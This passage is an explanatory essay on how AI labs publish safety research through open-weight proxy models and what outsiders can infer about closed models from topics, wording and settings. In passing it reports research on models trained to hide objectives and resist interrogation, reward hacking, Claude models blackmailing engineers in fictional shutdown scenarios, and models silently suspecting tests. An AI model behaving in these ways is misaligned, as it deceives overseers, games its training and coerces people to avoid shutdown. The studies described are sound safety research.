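# What AI labs still reveal when they publish safety findings only through open-weight proxy models

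## What is publishing through a proxy, and what is it meant to protect?

A company that builds large AI models publishes through a proxy when it finds something that bears on the safety of its own model but demonstrates the finding on a different model that anyone can download. Readers can repeat the experiment, while the company keeps most details of its own model private. An attentive outsider may still learn something about the private model from the choice of experiment, the published settings and the accompanying remarks.

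### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how training sets those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training then shapes how it behaves. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

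Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training begins. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. The batch size is the number of examples used to calculate each correction, and the data mix is the proportion of each kind of training data. These choices and the order of the training stages make up a training recipe.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their example is ChatGPT in a browser. The hidden procedure may include filters, web search and unseen instructions as well as the language model. The term also covers unreleased models. For an open-weight model, they require the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text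 into the units the model reads), an account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The training data and training code may stay secret, so "open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open-source".

Researchers can do more with a model when they have its weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examined 258 papers whose experiments needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight kinds of use. Five are impossible without the weights, and two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly need them. The eighth is prompting, which means typing something in and studying what comes out. It doesn't require the weights, and the researchers with closed models did little else. Developers can also withdraw closed models. Michaelov and colleagues mention a published comparison of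 two versions of GPT-3.5 that nobody can test again because the developer no longer offers them.

A lab that wants outsiders to test a finding about a model's training or internals needs a model whose weights it is willing to have public. This open-weight model is called a proxy. An in-house proxy comes from the lab that owns the closed model, such as gpt-oss from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A third-party proxy comes from another developer, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen when used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

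### The practice in three steps

The lab observes something in its closed model, then rebuilds the experiment on an open-weight proxy. It publishes the code, data and settings of the rebuilt version and keeps those of the original private.

Anthropic's "auditing game" is an example of this sequence. In early 2025 the company deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. The model sought high scores from a flawed reward model (the program that grades answers during reinforcement learning) and concealed that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the model they studied as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. The method described in that paper, which turns a model's internal activity into readable text, followed the same sequence, from Claude to released code and trained versions for open models.

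In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. They first trained it on the same invented documents as the original, which describe 52 biases of reward models. The original team then used reinforcement learning, but that needs complex infrastructure with little open-source support, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. A last round of training taught the model to resist interrogation. They released the model and its training data, and reported the hyperparameters: a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.00002 in the first stage and 0.0000005 in the two later ones, and the size of the small set of weights they added and trained while leaving Llama's own weights unchanged.

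The published Llama model is related to the original Claude variant but is not a copy of it. Two tricks for getting around the model's concealment had worked on the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, and both almost always failed on the finished Llama version. Anyone can download the Llama version and confirm how it behaves, but its behaviour is evidence about the Claude variant only to the extent that the two are alike.

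Labs can also build much larger releases on third-party proxies. Anthropic's *AuditBench* consists of 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers then repeated the suite on Qwen3-32B.

### What the lab keeps back, and why

Miller and colleagues say companies restrict access to closed models because they are concerned about intellectual property, competitiveness and revenue. Labs could be protecting roughly six kinds of information: the model's architecture and size, its training data, the training recipe, the use of compute (processing power), the behaviour of unreleased models, and the lab's research priorities. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

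A rival who knew a model's architecture and size could estimate what it costs to run, and so how far its owner could cut prices. Compute figures would show how large the model's budget was and how the lab divided it between pretraining, post-training and experiments. The safety argument for hiding either is weak, though such figures might help a less careful developer build something equally capable, and a malicious group might learn from a surprisingly low one that it has the means to build a dangerous capability.

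Training data takes a lot of labour to collect, filter and label, and a rival who knew the selection rules could skip some of it. Developers also filter data to remove dangerous knowledge and reduce copyright and privacy violations, so a detailed account of the data could invite lawsuits or show a malicious user what to put back. The training recipe has also become more valuable recently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger initial training runs. A post-training technique that took months to find may take only a page to describe. It may also improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as a way to make models do what people want, and it made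 commercial chatbots possible.

Labs may have more to protect when a model is unreleased. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant pointed to distillation, in which a developer cheaply acquires some of a stronger model's ability by training another model on its outputs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues for more openness about internally used models, but concedes that details of monitoring and security could help attackers, and that developers may hesitate to publish stress tests that their safeguards failed. Publishing those failures could also hurt a developer's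 reputation.

Research priorities are the hardest of the six to hide, because every publication shows that someone thought the subject worth studying. Rivals would like to know which lines of work a well-funded lab is pursuing and which it has dropped. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The safety reason for hiding priorities is that a lab's interest in a dual-use technique, one that could make models more capable as well as safer, may lead others to it.

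Labs also withhold safety research, whether or not it describes a particular model. *On closed-door AI safety research*, by a participant in the MATS research programme, collects accounts from current and former staff of several labs and sets out possible motives. Some are commercial. A lab may want to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its competitors when regulation tightens. It may want to avoid questions about why it doesn't use a safeguard it found too expensive. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad. Other motives are practical, since writing a good paper takes time and much useful engineering seems too minor to write up. Labs may also withhold research for safety reasons. Details of a successful attack on a released model help attackers, preliminary results can cause false alarm, and models trained on text about AI misbehaviour may learn to misbehave.

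Accounts from inside the labs differ on how much safety research they publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that the company does not publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it does publish most of its research on extinction-level risk, while Steven Adler, who had left, recalled pushback on several such projects. Two Anthropic researchers said that the company weighs the benefits of publishing against the drawbacks and leans towards publication. The MATS participant is confident that labs hold some safety research back but much less confident about why, and anecdotes like these can't support much more than that.

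A proxy serves only some of these motives. It lets a lab describe a technique without describing its product, and a fault in Llama is less newsworthy than the same fault in Claude. (One commenter on the MATS participant's post complained that the press had vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which it blackmailed people.) But a proxy adds work, because the lab must run the experiment a second time. It also doesn't stop future models from reading the paper, and a dual-use technique is still dual-use when demonstrated on a proxy.

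### Disclosure and leakage

A disclosure is a fact about the closed model that the lab states deliberately, such as Anthropic's statement that its auditing target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Leakage is what outsiders can infer beyond what the lab meant to state, and residual leakage is the leakage that remains after the lab moves its published experiments to a proxy.

The self-driving car industry offers a parallel. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work in it about why their companies seldom share crash data. Some interviewees, quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, feared that sharing the data would show how a company collects, stores and annotates it, and that this would reveal key parameters of the company's machine-learning models.

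Leakage seldom amounts to certainty, so it helps to define it as a justified change in an outsider's belief. Call the hypothesis H and the new evidence E. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, reads:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = (P(E | H) / P(E | not H)) × (P(H) / P(not H))

The last factor, the prior odds, is how probable the outsider thought H was compared with its negation before seeing E. The factor before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. Multiplying the two gives the outsider's new odds.

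In a hypothetical example, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab uses a certain training technique in its production models. The lab then publishes a paper on the technique, with every experiment run on a proxy. The outsider judges that the lab would be three times as likely to publish such a paper if it used the technique as it would be if it didn't. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.30/0.70 (about 0.43) by three gives odds of about 1.29, or a probability of 1.29/2.29, which is about 56%. The paper can raise the outsider's estimate this much without mentioning the production models.

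How much a paper leaks depends on the likelihood ratio. If the lab would have been just as likely to write the paper without using the technique, the ratio is one and nothing has leaked, even if readers become more confident that the lab uses it. This is why the change in belief must be justified. A justified change can still be in the wrong direction. In the illustration, there is still a 44% chance that the lab does not use the technique, in which case the paper has moved the outsider further from the truth. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who started at 5% would rise to only about 14% after reading the same paper. A second clue of equal strength would raise the first outsider's estimate from 56% to about 79%, but only if it is independent of the first, so a blog post announcing the paper would add nothing.

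The harm from a given change in a reader's beliefs depends on who the reader is. Rival labs care most about recipes, data and compute, because they can copy them. They can also act on weak evidence, since 56% confidence in a guess may be enough to justify a trial run. People who want to misuse a model care less about how the lab made it than about where its safeguards fail and what its monitoring misses.

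Regulators look for different things than rivals do. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A clue about compute that reveals strategy to a rival may therefore also help a regulator judge whether the law covers a model. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives officials a reason to compare what a lab publishes with what it knows. Developers may make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

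Litigants want to know about a lab's past, such as which works went into the training data, in a copyright holder's case, or when the lab first learned of a fault, in an injured user's. An inference from a proxy paper mainly helps them decide which documents to request.

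## What does the choice of which results to replicate reveal?

Rebuilding a finding on a proxy takes staff time and computing power, so a lab does it for only some of its findings, and outsiders can learn from which ones it picks. If a lab shows on Llama that a training method prevents cheating, it probably thinks cheating is worth preventing, and may have seen the problem in its own model. A paper published around the release of a new closed model may describe a method the lab used in that model. The author list can also be a clue, because a lab probably cares more about a project it assigns to senior staff than about one it gives to a visiting fellow.

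How much any of these clues should change a reader's beliefs depends on its likelihood ratio, which in turn depends on why labs publish some things and withhold others. Economists have studied a closely related problem since about 1980, with firms and investors in place of labs and outsiders.

### Why silence counts as bad news

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers who know that the seller knows. They concluded that the seller will disclose the quality, however bad it is.

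Suppose quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If all sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. Every seller above 0.5 would then do better by proving it. Once those sellers speak, buyers know that a silent seller is below 0.5 and offer only 0.25, so the sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 speak too. The offer then drops to 0.125, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford notes by Smith, gives a short proof. If a group of sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay each of them the group's average, so the best of the group, who are worth more, would gain by speaking.

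Real firms keep quiet about a great deal, and two later papers explained how they can. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosing in 1983. With a cost c, the seller discloses only above a threshold T, which solves

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The left side is what a seller exactly at the threshold gets by disclosing. The right side is the average quality of all sellers at or below the threshold, which is what buyers pay a seller who stays silent. On the scale from 0 to 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.2, sellers with quality below 0.4 stay silent, and buyers pay them 0.2. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses.

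The cost can be the expense of producing and checking the information, or the harm done when competitors use it. Using a proxy increases a lab's expense but reduces the harm from competitors. If the total cost fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the lab would publish every finding worth more than 0.2, and outsiders would value an unpublished finding at 0.1. In this model, a lab that can use proxies to publish at a lower cost has fewer innocent reasons to say nothing, so its remaining silences look worse.

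The second explanation is doubt about whether the sender knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers hold back information that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, since competitive harm can't be the reason there. In his model the manager may have no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore hide among those with none. If q is the chance that the manager is informed, μ the average value and F(T) the chance that a value falls below T, the threshold solves

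T = [(1 − q)μ + q F(T) E[x | x < T]] / [(1 − q) + q F(T)]

The right side is again the value investors put on silence, now averaged over managers who know nothing and managers who are hiding something. With values uniform between 0 and 1 and q at 50%, the equation reduces to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is about 0.41. The manager stays silent about 71% of the time and is hiding bad news in only 29% of those cases. If investors are 90% sure that the manager is informed, the threshold T falls to about 0.24.

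Smith suggests using Verrecchia's explanation where a firm plainly has the information and Dye's where investors can't tell. Both situations arise with AI labs. A lab knows how large its closed model is, so only the cost of disclosure can explain why it doesn't publish the figure. But outsiders often can't tell whether the lab has tested that model for a particular fault, so if it reports nothing, they should give considerable weight to the possibility that it has no result to report.

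### Where labs differ from these sellers

In these models of disclosure, every seller wants buyers to believe that its quality is as high as possible. A lab's results can't be ranked on a single scale like quality. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The research was good science but very bad publicity. A method that stopped the blackmail would be good publicity, but a rival could copy it. A missing result may therefore be embarrassing or valuable, and an outsider who assumes that every missing result is bad news will misread the valuable ones.

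Smith describes a similar result from economics, a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news makes another party, such as a potential competitor, more likely to harm the firm. In some of its equilibria, the firm discloses only middling values. A lab might likewise publish its middling results and withhold both its best methods and its worst failures.

The fixed cost in Verrecchia's model is also unrealistic. Smith notes the common criticism that the cost should depend on the firm's value, and for a lab it surely does, since rivals would most like to have the most useful training methods. The disclosure models also assume that whatever the sender discloses is true and provable. A proxy experiment can prove something about the proxy, but outsiders want to know about the closed model.

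Managers also forecast bad results more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, according to a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. They may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they delay. A lab that presents itself as careful has similar reasons to admit a fault, especially once it has a remedy. So when a lab publishes a failure, an outsider might reasonably think it more likely that the lab has already fixed it.

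The method behind the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.41 applies to labs, though the numbers themselves don't. An outsider has to ask what the lab would have published if the suspicion were false.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet physicist who, with Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. By 1942 he was in the armed forces. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he noticed that year that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their governments had classified the research. He was right, and *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* confirms that Western countries banned such publications after the war began.

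Flyorov wrote to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin. His inference was sound, but the letter to Stalin may not have started the Soviet bomb programme. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* cautions that it's unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A note in the Wilson Center's digital archive attributes the small programme that Stalin began in late 1942 or early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports on the Anglo-American project.

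His evidence was unusually good. He had worked on fission himself and knew what sort of papers to expect, and a lively, open subject had gone completely quiet. He still had to rule out the possibility that war had simply disrupted the research. Soviet work on fission had also stopped, as researchers joined the army and institutes moved east. From the gap in the journals, he could infer only that secret work probably existed, and he based the bomb in his sketch on his own calculations.

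A comparable clue today would be a lab's silence on a subject it used to publish on regularly, though this would be weaker evidence because labs often drop subjects and researchers often change jobs. Proxies can remove the clue altogether, since a lab that moves its experiments to Llama can keep publishing on a subject after its work on the closed model has become secret.

### Model Spec Midtraining and the Claude report

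Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists two closely related pieces of work for May 2026. One is *Model Spec Midtraining*, which found that training AIs to understand their model spec improved how well they generalised from later alignment training to new situations. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should think and behave, and midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and the later training that shapes behaviour. Anthropic counts the project among the work of its Fellows Program, which funds and mentors researchers for four months.

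A reader of that work would naturally wonder whether Anthropic trains Claude in the same way. There was already reason to think it did something similar, because *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which serves as Claude's spec, states that it plays a crucial role in training. The fellows' project also hinted that a lab might teach the spec as knowledge before training the behaviour.

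The other piece, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 8 May 2026), answered the question, so nobody had to rely on the hint. It describes how Anthropic changed Claude's safety training after the blackmail findings. One part of the new training uses stories about AIs that behave well, along with invented documents about the constitution that Claude wrote in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. The researchers trained a base model on this material, then on ordinary chat transcripts. A large set that emphasized the stories cut the blackmail rate in their tests from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a Haiku-class model, Claude's smaller size, the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

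Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on examples of good conduct works poorly when the examples leave out the reasons for it. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines to do something unethical, in scenarios much like those in the test. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the responses so that the assistant reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, did about as well as the best of the larger sets. The model trained on it also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

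According to the two pieces, Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, about six months before they appeared. The pieces also disclose details that no one could have guessed from the fellows' topic. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic has trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test.

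So the topic of *Model Spec Midtraining* revealed very little by itself. The general fact was public in January, and the specific one was deliberately disclosed in the same month. Readers can still only infer how the two projects are related, because *Teaching Claude Why* does not mention the fellows' work. The match in subject and date is consistent with Anthropic asking fellows to study a method it already used, or with the two groups pursuing the same idea in parallel.

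An attentive rival might have guessed earlier. Before Opus 4.5, the blog listed work on training models with documents about reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) in January 2025, on changing models' beliefs with invented documents in April, and on how deeply such beliefs take hold in October. The connection is easier to see in hindsight, because the blog's list for the same year also includes monitoring, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and hidden signals in training data. A rival at the time would have had to pick out the right topics without knowing which of the others were also relevant to Claude.

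### A topic published before the lab spoke

Inoculation prompting is a better test of what a topic reveals, because outsiders saw the method used on open-weight models before Anthropic said it had used it on Claude. On 16 October 2025, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) described a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen 2 7B on solutions to programming problems that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. Training on such solutions ordinarily teaches a model to cheat. The researchers added an instruction to every training prompt that explicitly asked for hard-coded answers. When they then tested the model with a normal prompt, it cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the instruction.

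Their explanation is that a model that already cheats when told to has less to learn from examples of cheating under that instruction, so training is less likely to make it cheat unprompted. They found similar effects with Mixtral on programming, Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews with a misleading cue, Gemma 2B on arithmetic with flattery, and Qwen on hostile Reddit replies. They used only supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples. They left reinforcement learning to later work and said nothing about how Anthropic trains Claude.

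By late November, Anthropic had published research on cheating during reinforcement learning that included a version of the same remedy. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the company said it already used the technique in real Claude training, as a backstop against undetected cheating. Anyone who guessed this in October had confirmation within six weeks.

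The guess would have had some support, because reward hacking is a practical problem for any lab that trains models to write code, the remedy takes almost no effort, and two of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic. But there was also good reason to doubt it. Wichers and colleagues discovered that Tan and colleagues were independently testing the same idea, and adopted their name for the technique. When two groups have the same idea at once, it may simply be circulating among researchers, so its appearance in a fellows' paper is weaker evidence about Anthropic's private practice.

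One correct guess can't show how reliable such guesses are, particularly when the case stands out because the lab later confirmed it. Measuring the likelihood ratio would require knowing how often Anthropic publishes methods it uses and how often it publishes methods it doesn't use, and only Anthropic has that information. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was already using the technique in October or adopted it after seeing the results. If Anthropic was already using it, the paper leaked a current practice. Otherwise, the paper only helped to predict a future one.

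### Are publication choices too noisy to read?

A sceptic could reply that fellows' interests, budgets and deadlines decide what appears, so the choice of topic reveals hardly anything about Claude. The design of the Fellows Program partly supports this objection. Anthropic says that mentors pitch ideas to fellows, who choose among them and shape the project. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing over four months. The programme expects them to work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces, and to aim for a paper or other public output.

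These conditions make some clues nearly worthless. Using Llama or Qwen is normal practice in the fellows programme, so an outsider can't conclude from it that Anthropic moved an experiment off Claude to hide something. The small models in the inoculation paper, mostly with 2 to 8 billion weights, suit a fellow's budget and are poor evidence of the scale at which Anthropic uses the method. Dates are also unreliable, since conference deadlines or the end of a cohort could easily explain why the blog has no entries for September 2025 and six for October.

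The topic itself is more reliable evidence, because fellows choose from what mentors offer. Anthropic says the questions are in line with its overall research priorities and include some of its highest-priority ones. A fellow's tastes may affect which idea gets chosen, but a mentor thought every idea on the list was worth offering. The choice of topic is still better evidence of what Anthropic considers important than of what it does to Claude.

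Noise of this kind moves the likelihood ratio closer to one, though not necessarily all the way. As an invented example, suppose that when a lab picks its own topics, it publishes on 30% of the methods it uses and 10% of those it doesn't, a ratio of three. Suppose also that fellows' tastes decide half of all cases, and that in those cases the publication rate is 20% whether or not the lab uses the method. The overall rates become 25% and 15%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A reader who had put the chance that the lab uses a method at 30% would, on seeing a paper about it, raise that to about 42%, rather than the 56% implied by a ratio of three.

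Three independent clues of that strength would raise the same reader's estimate to about 66%. But such clues are rarely independent. Three papers from one mentor may reflect a single person's enthusiasm, and counting each in full would overstate the evidence.

Staffing can help distinguish a lab's priorities from a fellow's. Amanda Askell, a lead author of Claude's constitution, and Chris Olah, who also helped write it, both worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. Their involvement would have suggested that the work mattered to how Anthropic trains Claude, even without the explicit statement about production models. A fellow's involvement is weaker evidence because the program has taken on more than 200 people since early 2025.

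The sceptic is therefore right about most individual papers and about nearly everything that follows from the programme's standard conditions. But repeated work on one topic by different senior people is harder to dismiss.

### How a fixed rule would weaken the signal

A lab could weaken the signal by deciding in advance how it will choose which findings to replicate. Suppose a lab has 20 findings, five of which concern methods it uses in its closed model. If it chooses freely, suppose it replicates three of those five and three of the other fifteen. An outsider who sees a replicated finding should then put the chance that the lab uses the method at 50%, up from 25% for a finding picked at random. If the lab instead draws six of the 20 by lottery, each finding has the same chance of selection and the estimate stays at 25%.

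The list, as well as the draw, has to be neutral. If it contains only problems the lab has seen in its closed model, every replication reveals that the closed model had the problem. The lab would need to mix in topics from elsewhere, such as suggestions from outside researchers. Fixed publication dates, perhaps twice a year, would keep outsiders from learning when a problem arose. Using the same team for every replication would make the author list uninformative.

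Exceptions are harder to handle. A lab will want to withhold a dangerous result, but if the rule otherwise covers everything on a public list, readers can identify that result from the gap, much as Flyorov drew his inference from the missing papers. Dye's model suggests a remedy, which is to withhold some harmless results too. If the lab needs to withhold 5% of results and also drops a random 20% of the rest, only about 21% of the gaps will conceal a dangerous result.

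The lab must also follow the rule when it would rather not. Smith points out that the firm in Verrecchia's model would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. When disclosure costs 0.2, the firm discloses 60% of the time and pays 0.12 on average, but its average price stays at 0.5 because good and bad news balance out. Once a good result arrives, however, the firm wants to publish it. A lab with a flattering result faces the same temptation, so outsiders would have little reason to trust a private promise. They could trust a list that the lab published beforehand if someone outside the company made the draw.

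Such a lottery would make a lab work on dull findings, and it would also hide information from other safety researchers as well as from the lab's rivals. At present, when a lab chooses to rebuild a result, those researchers learn that people with access to a closed model think the problem is serious.

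## What can outsiders infer from reported hyperparameters and training details?

A lab that rebuilds a finding on a proxy has to publish its settings so that others can repeat the experiment. A published learning rate or data mix may describe only the proxy, or the lab may have used the same value on its closed model. Labs seldom state which, so readers look for hints in the wording. Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders is a useful example because it covers both Claude and open-weight models and carefully distinguishes the details of each.

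### How a natural language autoencoder works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the numbers. Researchers call the list at a given layer an activation, and its length is the model's width. An activation holds much of what the model has computed about the text so far, but nobody can read it directly.

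In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models to translate a language model's activations into English and back. The activation verbalizer (AV) takes an activation h and produces a description z. The activation reconstructor (AR) then reconstructs h from z alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation. Both models start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The model under study doesn't change.

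Training reduces the reconstruction error:

L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ], with z drawn from AV(h)

This is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, averaged over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

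Plain copies of the model train badly because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore warm-start both models. They truncate texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model might be attending to at the cut. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the descriptions. This usually brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4.

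The reconstructor and verbalizer then train together, the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error, and a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, which helps keep the text readable. The trained autoencoders reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, but their descriptions still contain many false details because training rewards only good reconstruction.

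### What Anthropic ran on Claude and what it released

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took their main measurements on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the method in safety audits before releasing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the results suggested that the models often suspected they were being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic could hardly release the verbalizers for these models, because each is a fine-tuned copy of Claude, and anyone who downloaded one would have most of what the company keeps private about the model.

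For outsiders, Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for open models. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the account kitft, in *NLA Models*, lists a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each of four models. The file names give the layer that each pair reads:

| Open model | Layer read | Layers in the model | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 28 | 71% |
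| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 48 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 62 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 80 | 66% |

For the three Claude models, the researchers give only the layer's relative position, two-thirds of the way through. For Llama they give the layer number, 53, which is harmless because the model is publicly known to have 80 layers. If they had given the layer number for Opus 4.6, an outsider could have multiplied it by 1.5 to find the model's depth. The size of the reconstructor would have been equally revealing. Llama's reconstructor has about 47 billion weights, compared with 71 billion for the verbalizer, because it stops at the layer it reads. If the researchers had given the reconstructor's size for Claude, a reader could have estimated the size of the whole model.

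Both the open-weight proxies and Claude are read at about two-thirds depth, but the way Anthropic reports this for Claude reveals nothing about the model's scale.

### What the wording about Claude suggests

The researchers write that they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) "for our open model NLAs". This reinforcement-learning method samples several answers to the same question and favours those that score better than the rest of their group. For the Claude versions, the researchers say they used reinforcement learning with the same reward, but they don't name the algorithm.

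Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never wrote that Claude's versions used an algorithm other than GRPO, though it is a natural inference. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, one reader ran the Gemma 12B autoencoder on 40,000 tokens, found its descriptions shallower than those printed for Claude, and offered two explanations: Claude is a more capable model to begin with, and its versions used "a secret non-GRPO RL algorithm that might work better". But if Anthropic has a rule against naming any algorithm from its internal training systems, the researchers' paper would have the same wording even if they had used GRPO throughout.

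To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the researchers would have limited the sentence to open models 90% of the time if the algorithms differed and 45% of the time if they were the same. The likelihood ratio is two, so a reader who began with a 50% probability that the algorithms differed should move to about 67%. Even certainty would reveal little, because ruling out GRPO leaves many alternatives, and the algorithm that trains an autoencoder may not be the one that trained Claude.

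Outsiders don't have to guess how the weighting of chat data differed, because the researchers state that they gave activations from chats a 50% weight during reinforcement learning on the open models and did not upweight chat data for Claude. In the model card for *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, kitft lists the Gemma version's data as an equal mix of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. Both datasets are public, so outsiders can check the open-model side of the comparison themselves.

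The researchers also describe a training corpus in which about 95% of the text resembles pretraining data and the rest comes from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models. These proportions describe the text used to train a tool for reading Claude, not the text used to train Claude itself. This must be the corpus for the Claude versions of the tool, because the open versions used public data with far more chat. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the pretraining-like text came from Claude's real pretraining data, or how much text there was in total. The mix suggests that Anthropic keeps old post-training transcripts and lets its interpretability researchers use them, though this would surprise few rivals.

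In an appendix, the researchers report that they usually fine-tune the Claude autoencoders from a Claude model that has just been through supervised fine-tuning, or from an early snapshot taken during reinforcement learning. They say the results also appear to hold for the pretrained model and other branches. This confirms that Claude goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, the usual order in the industry. It also suggests that the interpretability team starts work before a model is finished, which makes sense if the tool has to be ready for a pre-release audit.

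If an autoencoder built on an early snapshot still works on the finished model, that doesn't establish that the rest of the reinforcement learning changed Claude's activations only a little. Open models offer some support for that inference. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained for one model works on lightly fine-tuned descendants with little loss of FVE. But the inference also requires that heavy training would make the autoencoder work less well, which a result about light fine-tuning can't show. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report "good transfer" without a figure and warn that they didn't study it carefully. Outsiders also don't know how much reinforcement learning Claude receives or how early the snapshot was taken.

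The researchers also don't list the hyperparameters or training budget for each Claude model, which they chose "pragmatically". Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku models throughout training. But the runs differed in the number of steps and in the compute per step, and the researchers caution against treating them as a controlled comparison across model sizes.

### Why the Gemma bill doesn't give Claude's

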